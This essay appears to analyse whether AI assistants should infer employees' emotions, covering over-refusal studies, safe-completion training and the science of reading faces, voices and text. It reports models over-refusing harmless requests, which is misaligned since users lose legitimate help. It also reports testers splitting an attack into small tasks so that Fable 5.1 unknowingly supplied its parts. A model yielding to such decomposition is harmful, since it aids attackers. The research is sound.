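Researchers call it "over-refusal" when a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model trained to avoid emotion inference could likewise refuse an employee who asks whether she sounds angry in her own draft.

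Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and these refusal rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful ones. Airavata, the model that refused most, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. So making a model refuse more doesn't necessarily make it safer.

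Most of those models are small and fairly old, and the leading assistants now do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. The model refused none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% in Anthropic's own app, which adds such instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% without them and 1.54% in the app.

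Models that accept audio can refuse harmless requests at high rates. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test built from harmless audio requests that seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. Average refusal rates fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. He et al. had earlier found the opposite error in GPT-4o, which refused a workplace request in writing but often granted it when it came with a recording.

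These figures don't settle whether an assistant should answer request 1, about an employee who may be angry or burnt out. A refusal counts as over-refusal only if the request was harmless, and people disagree about whether this one is. The research is more relevant to request 5 and to the many requests that merely mention somebody's feelings.

### Why people ask

A manager may want to rehearse telling an employee that she didn't get a promotion. The assistant can suggest how people commonly react to such news, and how to respond if she is upset or says nothing, without inferring what she feels.

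Another manager may be worried about an employee who has written that she hasn't slept for a week and can't face Monday. The assistant can point to those words and suggest how to offer help, without inferring anything from her tone. If the worry turns out to be mistaken, the manager will only have asked her a kind question. Refusing to discuss her message could leave her without help.

An investigator handling a harassment complaint may have hundreds of messages to read. An assistant can find threats, insults and repeated remarks about someone's appearance, and the investigator can check each one against the text.

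Some people find tone hard to read, including some autistic people and people working in a second language. One of them might ask an assistant whether "as per my last email" is a rebuke. Most of her colleagues can tell without asking, so a refusal would leave her at a disadvantage. An employee who wants the tone of her own draft checked has a similar need, and her request involves only her own feelings and her readers'.

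The business groups that opposed California's AB 1883 wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, and tools that identify who is in a building during an emergency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Oakland Privacy told legislators that employers could do all of this just as well by other methods. That argument partly supports the case for answering, because a system can recognise the words "call an ambulance" without concluding that the speaker is afraid.

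### Between refusing and complying

An assistant that receives request 1 has several options besides naming an emotion and refusing to discuss the messages. Suppose an employee called Dana has written, "As I said on Monday, it's in the folder", and later, "Can someone else take the client call? I've done the last four." A partial answer could combine these steps:

| Step | What the assistant could tell the manager |
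|---|---|
| Describe what is observable | Dana repeated something she had said on Monday, and asked for someone else to take a call after doing four. |
| Offer several explanations | She may be busy, annoyed, in a hurry, or brief in writing with everyone. |
| Decline to name a feeling | The messages don't show which of these is right, and they can't establish burnout. |
| Suggest asking | The manager could ask Dana how the calls are being shared out and what would help. |
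| Decline to score or rank | If the manager wants Dana's anger out of ten, or wants to know whether she is angrier than Tom, the assistant gives no number and no order. |

The first row may be the most useful to the manager. Dana has complained about her workload, and the manager can divide the calls more fairly without knowing how she feels about them.

A hedged answer, such as "She is probably angry, but I can't be sure," still names the feeling, so it protects Dana only if the manager takes the caveat seriously. Experiments on wording can test whether managers do. The partial answer in the table gives the manager no verdict to remember after she forgets the warning.

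*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how users react to replies of this kind. In the study, 480 people each rated eight replies, half of them while playing a user with a harmless motive and half while playing one with a harmful motive. Participants liked full answers best, followed by "partial compliance", a general answer without usable detail. Partial compliance lowered their opinion of the reply less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

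But "partial compliance" in that study meant a deliberately vague reply that hid the omission. In this debate, a partial answer is one where the assistant tells the user what it is withholding and why. That is closer to two other kinds of reply in the study, a refusal with an explanation and a refusal with related information, which participants rated between the extremes. Participants also preferred full answers when playing someone with a harmful motive. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant should withhold, especially when the person at risk is an employee who never sees the conversation.

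The reason an assistant gives for not complying also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the replies that didn't comply, 70% cited ethical grounds and only 1% cited the model's inability to do what the user wanted. A manager who is worried about Dana may take an ethical refusal as an accusation. If the messages don't contain the answer, the assistant can say so without judging the manager for asking.

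### Training a model to give partial answers

OpenAI developed one way to produce such replies for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to either answer a request or refuse it. Which they did depended too much on wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly. A model trained this way might refuse to say whether Dana is angry but readily "summarise Dana's attitude".

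Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. It has two stages, which work as follows:

1. The trainers give a reasoning model a request, together with the written safety policy for its topic. They tell it to consult the policy and choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.
2. They record the model's reasoning and its answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers.
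3. They train the new model on the original request and the recorded response, leaving the policy out, so that it learns to apply the policy unprompted.
4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the new model writes its own replies. One grader scores each reply for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is *h* × *s*.

Because the scores are multiplied, a reply earns little if either is low. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for good alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for request 1 show the effect:

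| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana is angry." | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The partial answer above | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The safety score in the first row depends on a policy that prohibits naming an employee's emotion. If the policy didn't mention emotions, "Dana is angry" could score 1.0 for safety and 0.9 overall, more than the partial answer. The method can teach a model to stay within a limit, but people have to set the limit.

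Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with an ambiguous purpose and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies were also slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and general safety advice 2.

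However, human reviewers who didn't use that scale agreed. On 2,000 requests, they found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The tests covered crime, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but not emotion inference. The private information was the kind a model might help someone find or disclose, which is different from a feeling that a model infers.

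OpenAI (2025) added the idea to its Model Spec that October, naming safe completion alongside refusal as an exception to following instructions. Researchers have also tried to get similar replies without retraining, by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering alternatives. Models still seldom give part of what a user wants. In the tests by Li and colleagues, only 4% of replies did, although 39% of refusals included some substantive alternative help. The prompts were all harmful, so there may often have been no safe part to give.

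### Caveats as cover

Critics object that a manager who has already made up her mind can use a careful answer to justify her decision. She might ask about Dana, get four explanations, pick "annoyed" and write in Dana's file that an AI analysis raised concerns about her attitude. The audit manager who hoped emotion software would help her "build a case" might find the partial answer nearly as useful as a definite one.

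The best reply is to keep quotable verdicts out of the answer. That takes care with the description as well as the conclusion, because "clipped, hostile wording" attributes an attitude to Dana while appearing only to describe her words. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Fable 5.1, which tended to refuse a harmful request and then continue into closely related detail. In one case it declined to give a drug dose for injection and then described how to inject more safely. (Anthropic graded these replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.)

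An assistant can also change its answer when the manager reveals her purpose. If she says she is preparing a disciplinary case, it can help her set out what Dana did, with dates and quotations, and leave out Dana's feelings. She could still misquote the result, but if the assistant refused, she could also write "hostile" in the file on her own authority. The risk of misquotation is therefore a reason against partial answers only if the assistant's involvement makes the accusation more persuasive, which it may well do.

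### From one question to thousands

A manager's reasonable question about one employee can become surveillance when software is used to answer it for everyone. A company that assessed each of its 3,000 employees weekly would produce 156,000 assessments a year. Spending ten seconds on the caveats in each would take about 433 hours, so the company would probably reduce each assessment to a number or a colour. For most of those employees, nobody would have had a particular reason to ask or a plan to speak to them afterwards. The safeguards in a partial answer only work if someone reads it and can act on it.

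Products of roughly this kind exist. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis quotes an article about Teramind, a monitoring product used by more than 10,000 companies. Teramind lets employers set thresholds for alerts about "toxic communication tone or language". An alert for tone is closer to emotion inference than an alert for a racial slur, which identifies words that anyone can check.

Defenders of answering can therefore accept a single question and reject a stream of them, but an assistant can't always tell which it is getting. A request that lists fifty names or asks for a column of scores is obvious. But software can also send the model one message at a time, and each would look like a single question. Only the developer or the deployer can see the pattern. Anthropic monitors for violations of its usage policy, which bars customers from scoring people on their social behaviour without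 notice or consent, and from spreading prohibited work across several accounts to avoid detection. An assistant that answers single questions depends on this kind of enforcement to catch the stream.

### Rebuilding the score

Even if an assistant never gives an emotion score, an employer could build one from answers that each only describe text. HR could ask how many of each employee's messages contain a complaint, how many omit a greeting and how many are under five words, then add the counts in a spreadsheet and label the total "negativity".

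Tests in computer security show that splitting a task into small requests without revealing its purpose can work. Anthropic reports ten sessions in which external testers gave Fable 5.1 small tasks without disclosing the target or the overall aim. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working attack with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled it from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. The other six produced no working attack. Counting greetings is much easier than writing an attack, so an employer using this method would need less skill and probably no second model.

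An assistant could refuse to produce such counts for named employees when their only apparent use is to compare people's attitudes. But it couldn't refuse every task involved in producing them without also refusing to summarise email or count words. This objection therefore also applies to a policy of refusal, unless the developer is willing to give up a good deal of ordinary office work. The assistant can still avoid claiming that the total measures how anybody feels.

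### What this position would still refuse

An assistant should still refuse some requests, including any that require an unlawful inference, even if it could state the limits of its answer. Defenders of this position would refuse request 2, the weekly emotion score, because a number can't convey alternative explanations and HR wants one for every employee. The assistant could offer to draft an anonymous survey instead.

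They should also refuse most of request 3, which asks who looks bored or hostile in stills from a video call. Even describing the pictures can be harmful. If a manager asks who is hostile and the assistant replies that Tom is frowning, it has in effect called Tom hostile. It would do better to explain that a still can't show whether someone is hostile, leave out the frowns, and suggest asking the team what they thought of the meeting.

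Request 1 gets the partial answer. People who would refuse the request because the science is weak could accept nearly all of that answer, since it contains no claim about what Dana feels. But it might not satisfy someone who objects on privacy grounds, because even a list of possible explanations encourages the manager to speculate about something Dana kept to herself.

Request 4 asks about the mood of 400 anonymous comments. The assistant would answer by reporting what people praised and criticised, and would add that the comments don't show what those who didn't respond think. It should be more cautious if HR wants to know which sites are angriest. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the California Federation of Labor Unions told legislators that a company which analyses employee surveys claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups were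 most likely to unionise.

The assistant answers request 5 most fully. It can tell the employee that her second paragraph reads as impatient and suggest a milder version. If she asks whether her boss's message means he is angry with her, the assistant answers as it does for the manager in request 1. It describes what her boss wrote, offers several ways to read it, and suggests that she ask him.

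## How far faces and voices reveal emotion

A manager who asks which people in a still from a video look hostile assumes that faces show feelings clearly enough to read. For decades, the leading theory of emotion supported that assumption. Critics have since weakened the theory considerably, while its defenders have gathered new evidence and changed some of their claims. The two sides often disagree less about the data than about what the data would have to show to support the theory.

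### Six emotions and six faces

The American psychologist Paul Ekman called happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise "basic" emotions. In his theory, all humans share these emotions, and each has its own pattern of facial movements. The theory allows for angry people who don't scowl, since people hide their feelings and cultures have different norms for showing them. But it predicts that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for an onlooker to infer anger from a scowl.

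Barrett and colleagues trace the six faces to Charles Darwin, who was inspired by earlier photographs and drawings and in 1872 stipulated which expression belonged to which emotion. Ekman's best-known evidence came a century later from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. He told them short stories, such as one about the death of a child, and asked them to show the face they would make. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Americans recognised these faces with high accuracy, and many researchers concluded that the expressions were universal.

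The figures in the Barrett review are more mixed. Thirty-four American students watched videotapes of nine Fore people and chose from six emotions, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

Much of the later evidence also came from asking people to match posed faces to a short list of words. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that ordinary adults give the expected answer about 80% of the time on one standard set of photographs. Barrett and colleagues think this method inflates agreement, because the faces are exaggerated and people can eliminate words they have already used. With this method, people even agree on which made-up expressions match invented emotions. They agree less when they describe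 the faces in their own words.

Trobriand Islanders, who live in Papua New Guinea like the Fore, matched Ekman's photographs of the Fore to his emotion labels no more often than they would have by chance. They read the wide-eyed gasp, an expression of fear according to the theory, as a threat.

All these experiments test what people see in a face, but the manager needs to know what people's faces do when they are bored or angry. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the dominance of Ekman's theory may have kept researchers focused on perception.

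### What the 2019 review found

Barrett and her four co-authors, who came from different theoretical traditions, reviewed both kinds of study. They adapted their standards from earlier work by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, a leading defender of basic emotions. Under these standards, the evidence for reliability is strong if people make the predicted face in at least 70% of episodes of an emotion, moderate from about 40% to 69%, and weak from 20% to 39%. Below 20%, the evidence doesn't support the theory. They used the same bands for specificity.

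In a typical experiment on facial movement, researchers show volunteers something meant to provoke an emotion, film their faces and ask what they feel. Trained coders then use a numbered list to record each movement, such as raised cheeks or lowered brows, without naming an emotion. The researchers have to rely on the volunteers' reports of what they feel because no known bodily measure separates one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same.

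The review relies partly on a 2018 analysis that pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites the review and puts the rate of scowling in anger at about 30%. The number depends on which studies researchers include and whether they count a partial scowl, but by any of these figures, most angry people do not scowl.

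People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, or, as Barrett mentions in her essay republished by Pocket, when they have gas. Most studies don't report how often the predicted face appears without the emotion, so the review lists specificity as unknown for most groups:

| Whose faces | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in laboratories | Weak | Unknown |
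| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneous | Unclear | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

The theory fits posed expressions best. But someone who poses anger shows what she believes an angry face looks like, and the review found that spontaneous expressions often differ from posed ones.

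Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied whether judo fighters who had just won a match showed a "Duchenne smile", which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which psychologists have often taken as a sign of real pleasure. Only 8 of 55 winners did, all while interacting with somebody. In a second study, 25 of 119 did. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner said he was. People on a video call always have an audience, so their smiles may be just as social.

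Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the faces of people in small, remote societies while they were feeling an emotion. The claim that people everywhere make the same faces is therefore untested in those societies and could still be true.

The review covers six emotions, and most of the experiments used photographs or short film clips. A clip may not make a volunteer angry enough to scowl, so people in real quarrels could show anger more clearly than these averages suggest. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it was premature to use face-reading technology to decide what people feel.

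### Whether 0.3 is a lot

In three further meta-analyses, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, measured the link between emotions and the six faces:

- When they counted only complete expressions, coded movement by movement, the average rate at which emotion and face occurred together was 0.13.
- When they also counted partial expressions, it was 0.23.
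- The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The link between emotion and facial expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions they studied "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply published two years later, accepts the calculations but points out that the link is up to one and a half times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than about three-quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. The reply also objects to the exclusion of some studies, such as those that followed the same person through several emotions, and argues that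 including them would have shown a stronger link.

Both descriptions can be right, because a correlation of 0.3 can be respectable evidence for a theory while revealing little about how a particular colleague feels. Suppose the strengths of her feelings and expressions both follow bell curves. An onlooker sees that her expression is stronger than usual and guesses that her feeling is too. For a correlation *r*, the guess is right with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 60% when *r* is 0.30, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

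The objection about studies of the same person has some merit. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed tennis players through competitive matches and found that experience and expression correlated at 0.58 for positive emotions after won points and 0.64 for negative emotions after lost ones. By the same formula, the onlooker would be right about 70% and 72% of the time. After won points, the odds of a visible expression roughly doubled with each step up in how strongly players said they felt, whether the players or outside coders judged the expression.

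But a tennis match is a nearly ideal place for an onlooker to read emotion. She knows who just won the point, the emotions are strong, and the players have less reason to hide them than an employee in a budget meeting. She also needs many observations of the same player to know what is usual for him. A manager may have learned this about her team over years of working together, but an assistant can't learn it from a few stills.

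### Actors with detailed scripts

One explanation for the weak results is that experimenters use bland, unrealistic situations. The actors study used Howard Schatz's photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios he had given them. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming motorcycle.

The researchers asked 839 people to read the scenarios without the photographs and rate how much each would evoke 13 emotions, including anger, interest, contempt and pride. They labelled each scenario with its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders then recorded the facial movements in 604 photographs, and the researchers compared those movements with the ones basic emotion theory predicts.

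The match was weak for most of the emotions. Awe had the best score, but only two scenarios evoked it. Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenarios, and half of all scowls occurred in scenarios with some other emotional meaning. Faces were no more predictable in the more intense scenarios, and false alarms were more common, perhaps because these scenarios evoked several emotions at once.

At work, the share of scowls that mean anger may be even lower than half. About a fifth of the actors' scenarios involved anger, and anger is probably rarer than that at work. If employees behaved like the actors but were angry only 5% of the time, about one scowl in six would mean anger.

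Other volunteers rated the photographs alone or together with their scenarios. Ratings of the two together correlated more strongly with the scenario (0.74 on average) than with the face (0.56). The face still added information, and for anger it contributed more than the scenario did.

The study used posed photographs, and nobody asked the actors what they felt. It compared their expressions with the emotions readers thought the script called for. It therefore can't show how often an angry employee scowls, although it does show that people skilled at conveying anger don't rely on a single facial expression.

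### The case that faces reveal more

Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen have moved away from the six-face list. They argue that faces express many more emotions, and that researchers miss this when they look only for a few fixed patterns.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression (*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, 2021). They used it to examine which expressions appeared in which settings, such as weddings or sporting competitions, in six million public videos from 144 countries (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). Each kind of expression was associated with a distinct set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that people in different countries make similar faces in similar situations,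 and it comes from daily life on a much larger scale than laboratory studies allow.

However, the 70% isn't an accuracy rate, and the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos how they felt. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* makes this point and adds that everyone who labelled expressions to train the network was an English speaker in India. Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, called its use of video and context "absolutely a step forward".

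A later experiment is more relevant to the manager's question because it did collect self-reports. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. The participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions, or distinguishable kinds of feeling, and their faces predicted at least 12 of these. This is hard to reconcile with the view that faces reveal little beyond whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

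The experiment also found "massive individual differences" in experience. With 45,000 reactions, researchers can detect a pattern that would seldom identify one person's feeling from one picture. The result shows that faces contain information about a dozen kinds of feeling, but not how often an onlooker would correctly judge what Tom feels.

Other studies find that how much a face reveals varies by emotion. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found 13 distinctive facial patterns, some shared by two emotions, while five emotions, including admiration, had none. The pattern for interest was a sideways head movement. If interest shows in movement, a manager using a still image to judge who is bored would miss that clue.

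### Whether observers' labels count as evidence

A dispute about what makes a reading correct underlies these studies. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) explain in *The emotion–facial expression link* that if emotions are innate and displayed on the face, recognising them doesn't depend on who is looking. On the rival, constructivist view, emotions are socially constructed, and the onlooker helps supply a face's meaning.

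Defenders of basic emotions trust observers because, if expressions evolved to communicate, the ability to read them probably evolved too. Broad agreement about what a face expresses therefore suggests that the expression is a real signal. Barrett and colleagues reply that agreement alone does not show that observers are right. An observer recognises anger only if the person is verifiably angry, and otherwise has merely attributed anger to her. In her essay, Barrett makes the same objection to the six-million-video study, whose human raters had labelled facial movements in emotional terms. She argues that such systems detect movements, not their psychological meaning.

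Critics usually check faces against self-reports, which are also human judgements. Barrett and colleagues admit that this limits every experiment in the field, since nobody can be certain that an emotion is present. Errors in self-reports also make the link between faces and emotions look weaker than it is. If 30% of the variation in people's reports and 20% of the variation in measured expressions were random noise, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.30. But correcting for this noise would raise the onlooker's success rate only from 60% to 63%, so reading emotion from a single face would probably still be unreliable.

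The two camps agree on a good deal. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance predicts, and that faces matter in communication. They also quote Keltner and his co-author Daniel Cordaro, from the other camp, as writing that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial or vocal cues and every experience of emotion. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, and argues that an emotion can have evolved without a distinct facial expression.

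Jessica Tracy, another critic of the 2019 review's approach, and her co-authors also want researchers to measure voice and movements of the head and body, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. van Heijst and Kret (2025) argue that the rival theories could complement each other because they address different questions. A manager who has only a still image lacks the movement, voice and touch that the theory's defenders now look to.

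### Office workers at their desks

Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, tested face-reading software on fifteen employees of a large technology company, mostly in research roles, who did their office work in front of a webcam for a day. The software estimated how much their faces showed anger, contempt, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. About every half hour, the employees also wrote in a diary what they were doing and how they felt.

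The researchers had both a software reading and a diary entry for 215 moments. They reduced each to positive, neutral or negative, which is a much easier test than telling anger from sadness. The software almost always labelled people neutral, so the researchers ignored that label and used the strongest remaining emotion. That emotion matched the diary 35.4% of the time, about as often as guessing among three options would.

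The software's underlying method had an advertised accuracy of about 87%, but its developers had trained it on labels from people looking at pictures of faces. Matching those labels is not quite the same task as matching what staff say they feel. Still, an employer who saw only the 87% would badly misjudge how well the software matched its staff's own reports.

Some of the errors had simple causes. The software classified one participant's yawns as surprise. Another participant, who was short and sat far from her screen, looked up at it in a way that the software labeled as anger. A third thought the software might have detected contempt when he or she glanced at people walking past his or her office.

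Kaur and colleagues then tried to improve the match. They looked for moments when an emotion rose above the person's own average, ignored labels that were present almost all day, and counted concentrated work as positive if the software had labeled it negative or neutral. This raised the match to 58.6%. After these changes, the software labeled a good mood as bad, or the reverse, in only 15 of the 215 moments. Most of the remaining errors involved neutral feelings.

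The improved figure is probably too optimistic, because the rule about concentration came partly from interviews with the same 15 people. The figure also depended on keyboard and mouse activity and on how close people sat to the screen. An assistant given a single still image has none of this data, nor any information about how the person's face usually looks.

In interviews the next day, participants compared charts of the readings with their diaries and judged 85% of the moments to be accurately described. Kaur and colleagues warn that low expectations may have influenced the participants. The participants were also judging the record of their computer activity, not just the emotion labels. People may also find a plausible reading convincing even when it contradicts what they wrote the day before.

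The study lasted one day and involved 15 people at one company, so its percentages could easily change in a larger sample. *WELD* (2025), by contrast, presents several years of facial-expression data from a single workplace's security cameras, and notes that studies that repeatedly ask people how they feel rarely last more than four weeks. Longer recordings can show how expressions change over months, but not which labels are wrong unless the employees also say how they felt.

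### Voices and general assistants

A voice recording captures some of what a still photo leaves out, such as timing and changes in loudness. Defenders of basic emotion theory count vocal sounds among the signals of emotion, while Barrett says in her essay that voices vary as much as faces do. Here too, the result depends heavily on what observers' judgments are compared with. In El-Tawil and colleagues' recorded monologues, observers' ratings matched the speakers' own poorly.

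In tests of AI models on voices, the correct answer is often defined instead as the emotion that an actor was trying to convey, as in He and colleagues' test of GPT-4o. A good score shows only that the model can recognise acted emotion, whereas an irritated employee who is trying to sound polite is hiding what she feels.

Murzaku and Rambow tested four general audio models in 2025, and all four did well on two standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks use observers' labels as the right answers, so a high score means that a model's labels match what listeners hear. Such a model would help an employee check how her own voicemail sounds, but its output is weak evidence of what a speaker feels.

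The untuned general models in the 2025 survey did worse on faces than specialised ones, though newer assistants may well have caught up. That wouldn't by itself answer the objection that the evidence is weak, because a model that agrees perfectly with observers also makes the same mistakes they do.

General assistants have an advantage over the software in Kaur's study because they can take a description of the situation into account, which critics of face-reading have long asked for. If a manager explains that Tom had just learnt that his project was cancelled, an assistant can sensibly say that he might be upset, but it could say so without the picture. In the actors study, people usually learnt more from the scenario than from the face, so an assistant that improves when it has the context may be drawing little from the face.

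### Who gets misread

Kaur and colleagues found that the software detected some sadness for at least 90% of the day in all nine women, but not in most of the six men. They think this fits earlier research on differences in how women and men express emotion. Yet in their diaries, the group as a whole recorded a fairly even mixture of positive, neutral and negative feelings. A simpler explanation may be that the software classified something about the women's faces at work as sadness. Either way, an employer who compared raw sadness scores would conclude that its female staff were unhappier.

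*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found that many facial movements represented similar experiences in Japan and the Western countries studied, but differed in intensity. Software that judged everyone by Western intensities could therefore misjudge how strongly a Japanese employee felt.

Disability and anatomy also affect how well faces reveal emotion. The review found at best weak evidence that people blind from birth make the facial expressions predicted for each emotion, and no support for the claim that they make each expression only when feeling the matching emotion. Facial muscles vary in size and arrangement even among healthy people, some of whom lack parts of certain muscles. Disorders that cause laughter or tears without the matching feeling would mislead any system that relied on the face.

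A sample of 15 is too small to show whether errors differ by race or disability. To find out, researchers would need to compare the software's readings for each group with its members' own reports, and count each kind of error separately. Suppose software is right about 80% of the people in each of two groups, but its errors are mostly missed anger in one group and false detections of anger in the other. Its accuracy would be the same for both, but only people in the second group would regularly be wrongly labeled angry.

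### What would settle request 3

The review covered six emotions and the actors study covered 13, but neither included boredom or hostility. The strongest evidence against reading faces therefore applies only indirectly to request 3, where a manager wants to know who is bored or hostile. To test boredom directly, researchers could record ordinary video calls at several companies and, at random moments, privately ask each person how bored they are, guaranteeing that the employer will never see the answers. They could then give an assistant the stills from those moments.

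The assistant would also have to judge the same moments from a description of the meeting alone, to show whether seeing the faces in the stills improved its judgments. If the faces helped, the researchers could measure by how much, and check whether the improvement held for new people, in other companies and in each demographic group.

How accurate an assistant must be at detecting boredom depends on how common boredom is. If people are bored in 10% of moments, more than half of the moments it flags as boredom will be correct only if its false alarm rate is less than a ninth of its detection rate. An assistant that caught 70% of the bored moments would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 7.8% of the others. If it did this in several independent studies, a developer could no longer refuse to identify boredom on the grounds that faces don't show it.

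The same experiment couldn't settle the question about hostility, which is a lasting tendency that a person's report at one moment can't establish. Researchers would have to follow people for months, collect self-reports and records of how they treated colleagues, and then show that a few still images predicted how hostile each person was.

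## How far written messages reveal emotion

An employee can express a feeling more plainly in writing than through any facial movement, for example by typing "I'm furious about the new rota". An assistant that repeats this sentence to her manager is passing on a self-report and has inferred almost nothing. So the weak link between faces and feelings doesn't prove that messages are just as uninformative.

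On the other hand, people control what they write more than they control their faces. They can delete an angry sentence before anyone sees it, and they usually know who will read the rest. *Once more with feeling*, which analysed millions of feelings that Facebook users attached to their posts, found that people with larger and more varied networks shared fewer emotions. Office chat channels also have mixed audiences, which often include the writer's manager.

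Office manners and sarcasm can also mislead a reader. Someone who feels no gratitude may write "Many thanks!", and someone who is content may reply with just "Fine". Li and colleagues point out that "I love morning classes" could be sincere or sarcastic, and a reader may have to know the writer to tell which.

### Counting emotion words

For years, psychologists mostly measured emotion in text by counting words. Their usual program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, has lists of positive and negative emotion words and calculates the share of a text's words that appear on each list. Several research teams took a rise in negative words to mean the writers felt worse.

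Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...*, tested whether the number of emotion words in people's Facebook posts tracks how they feel. Across four studies, 311 young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, and the researchers compared these reports with their posts. The word counts neither predicted people's feelings nor were predicted by them. But judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did predict the writers' feelings in every analysis.

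An earlier comparison, *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015), did find a very weak link between the emotions people reported and the emotion words they used. The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2 among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users.

*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun et al., 2020) studied everyday speech instead of posts. For a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded short clips of their conversations, and four times a day they reported their emotions. Across 1,579 matched observations, the emotion words in the transcripts had no significant association with how the students felt, and talking more was a better sign of good mood.

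People who listened to the clips, and so heard voices as well as words, did better than the word counts. Their ratings followed changes in a student's positive emotion fairly well (0.37, on a scale much like a correlation) and changes in negative emotion less well (0.16). But the correlation was only 0.13 for telling generally happy students from less happy ones, and for negative emotion it wasn't statistically significant. This matters for request 2, the weekly emotion score, because HR would probably use the scores to compare employees.

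*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) is the closest of these studies to workplace chat. The researchers installed a keyboard app on the phones of Dutch-speaking volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, and asked them up to ten times a day for two weeks how they felt. For 59 of them, the app recorded 3,929 stretches of typing within half an hour of a rating. The statistically significant correlations between typed words and feelings ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. When the researchers tested predictions on data they had set aside, the words explained between 0% and 1% of the variation in feelings.

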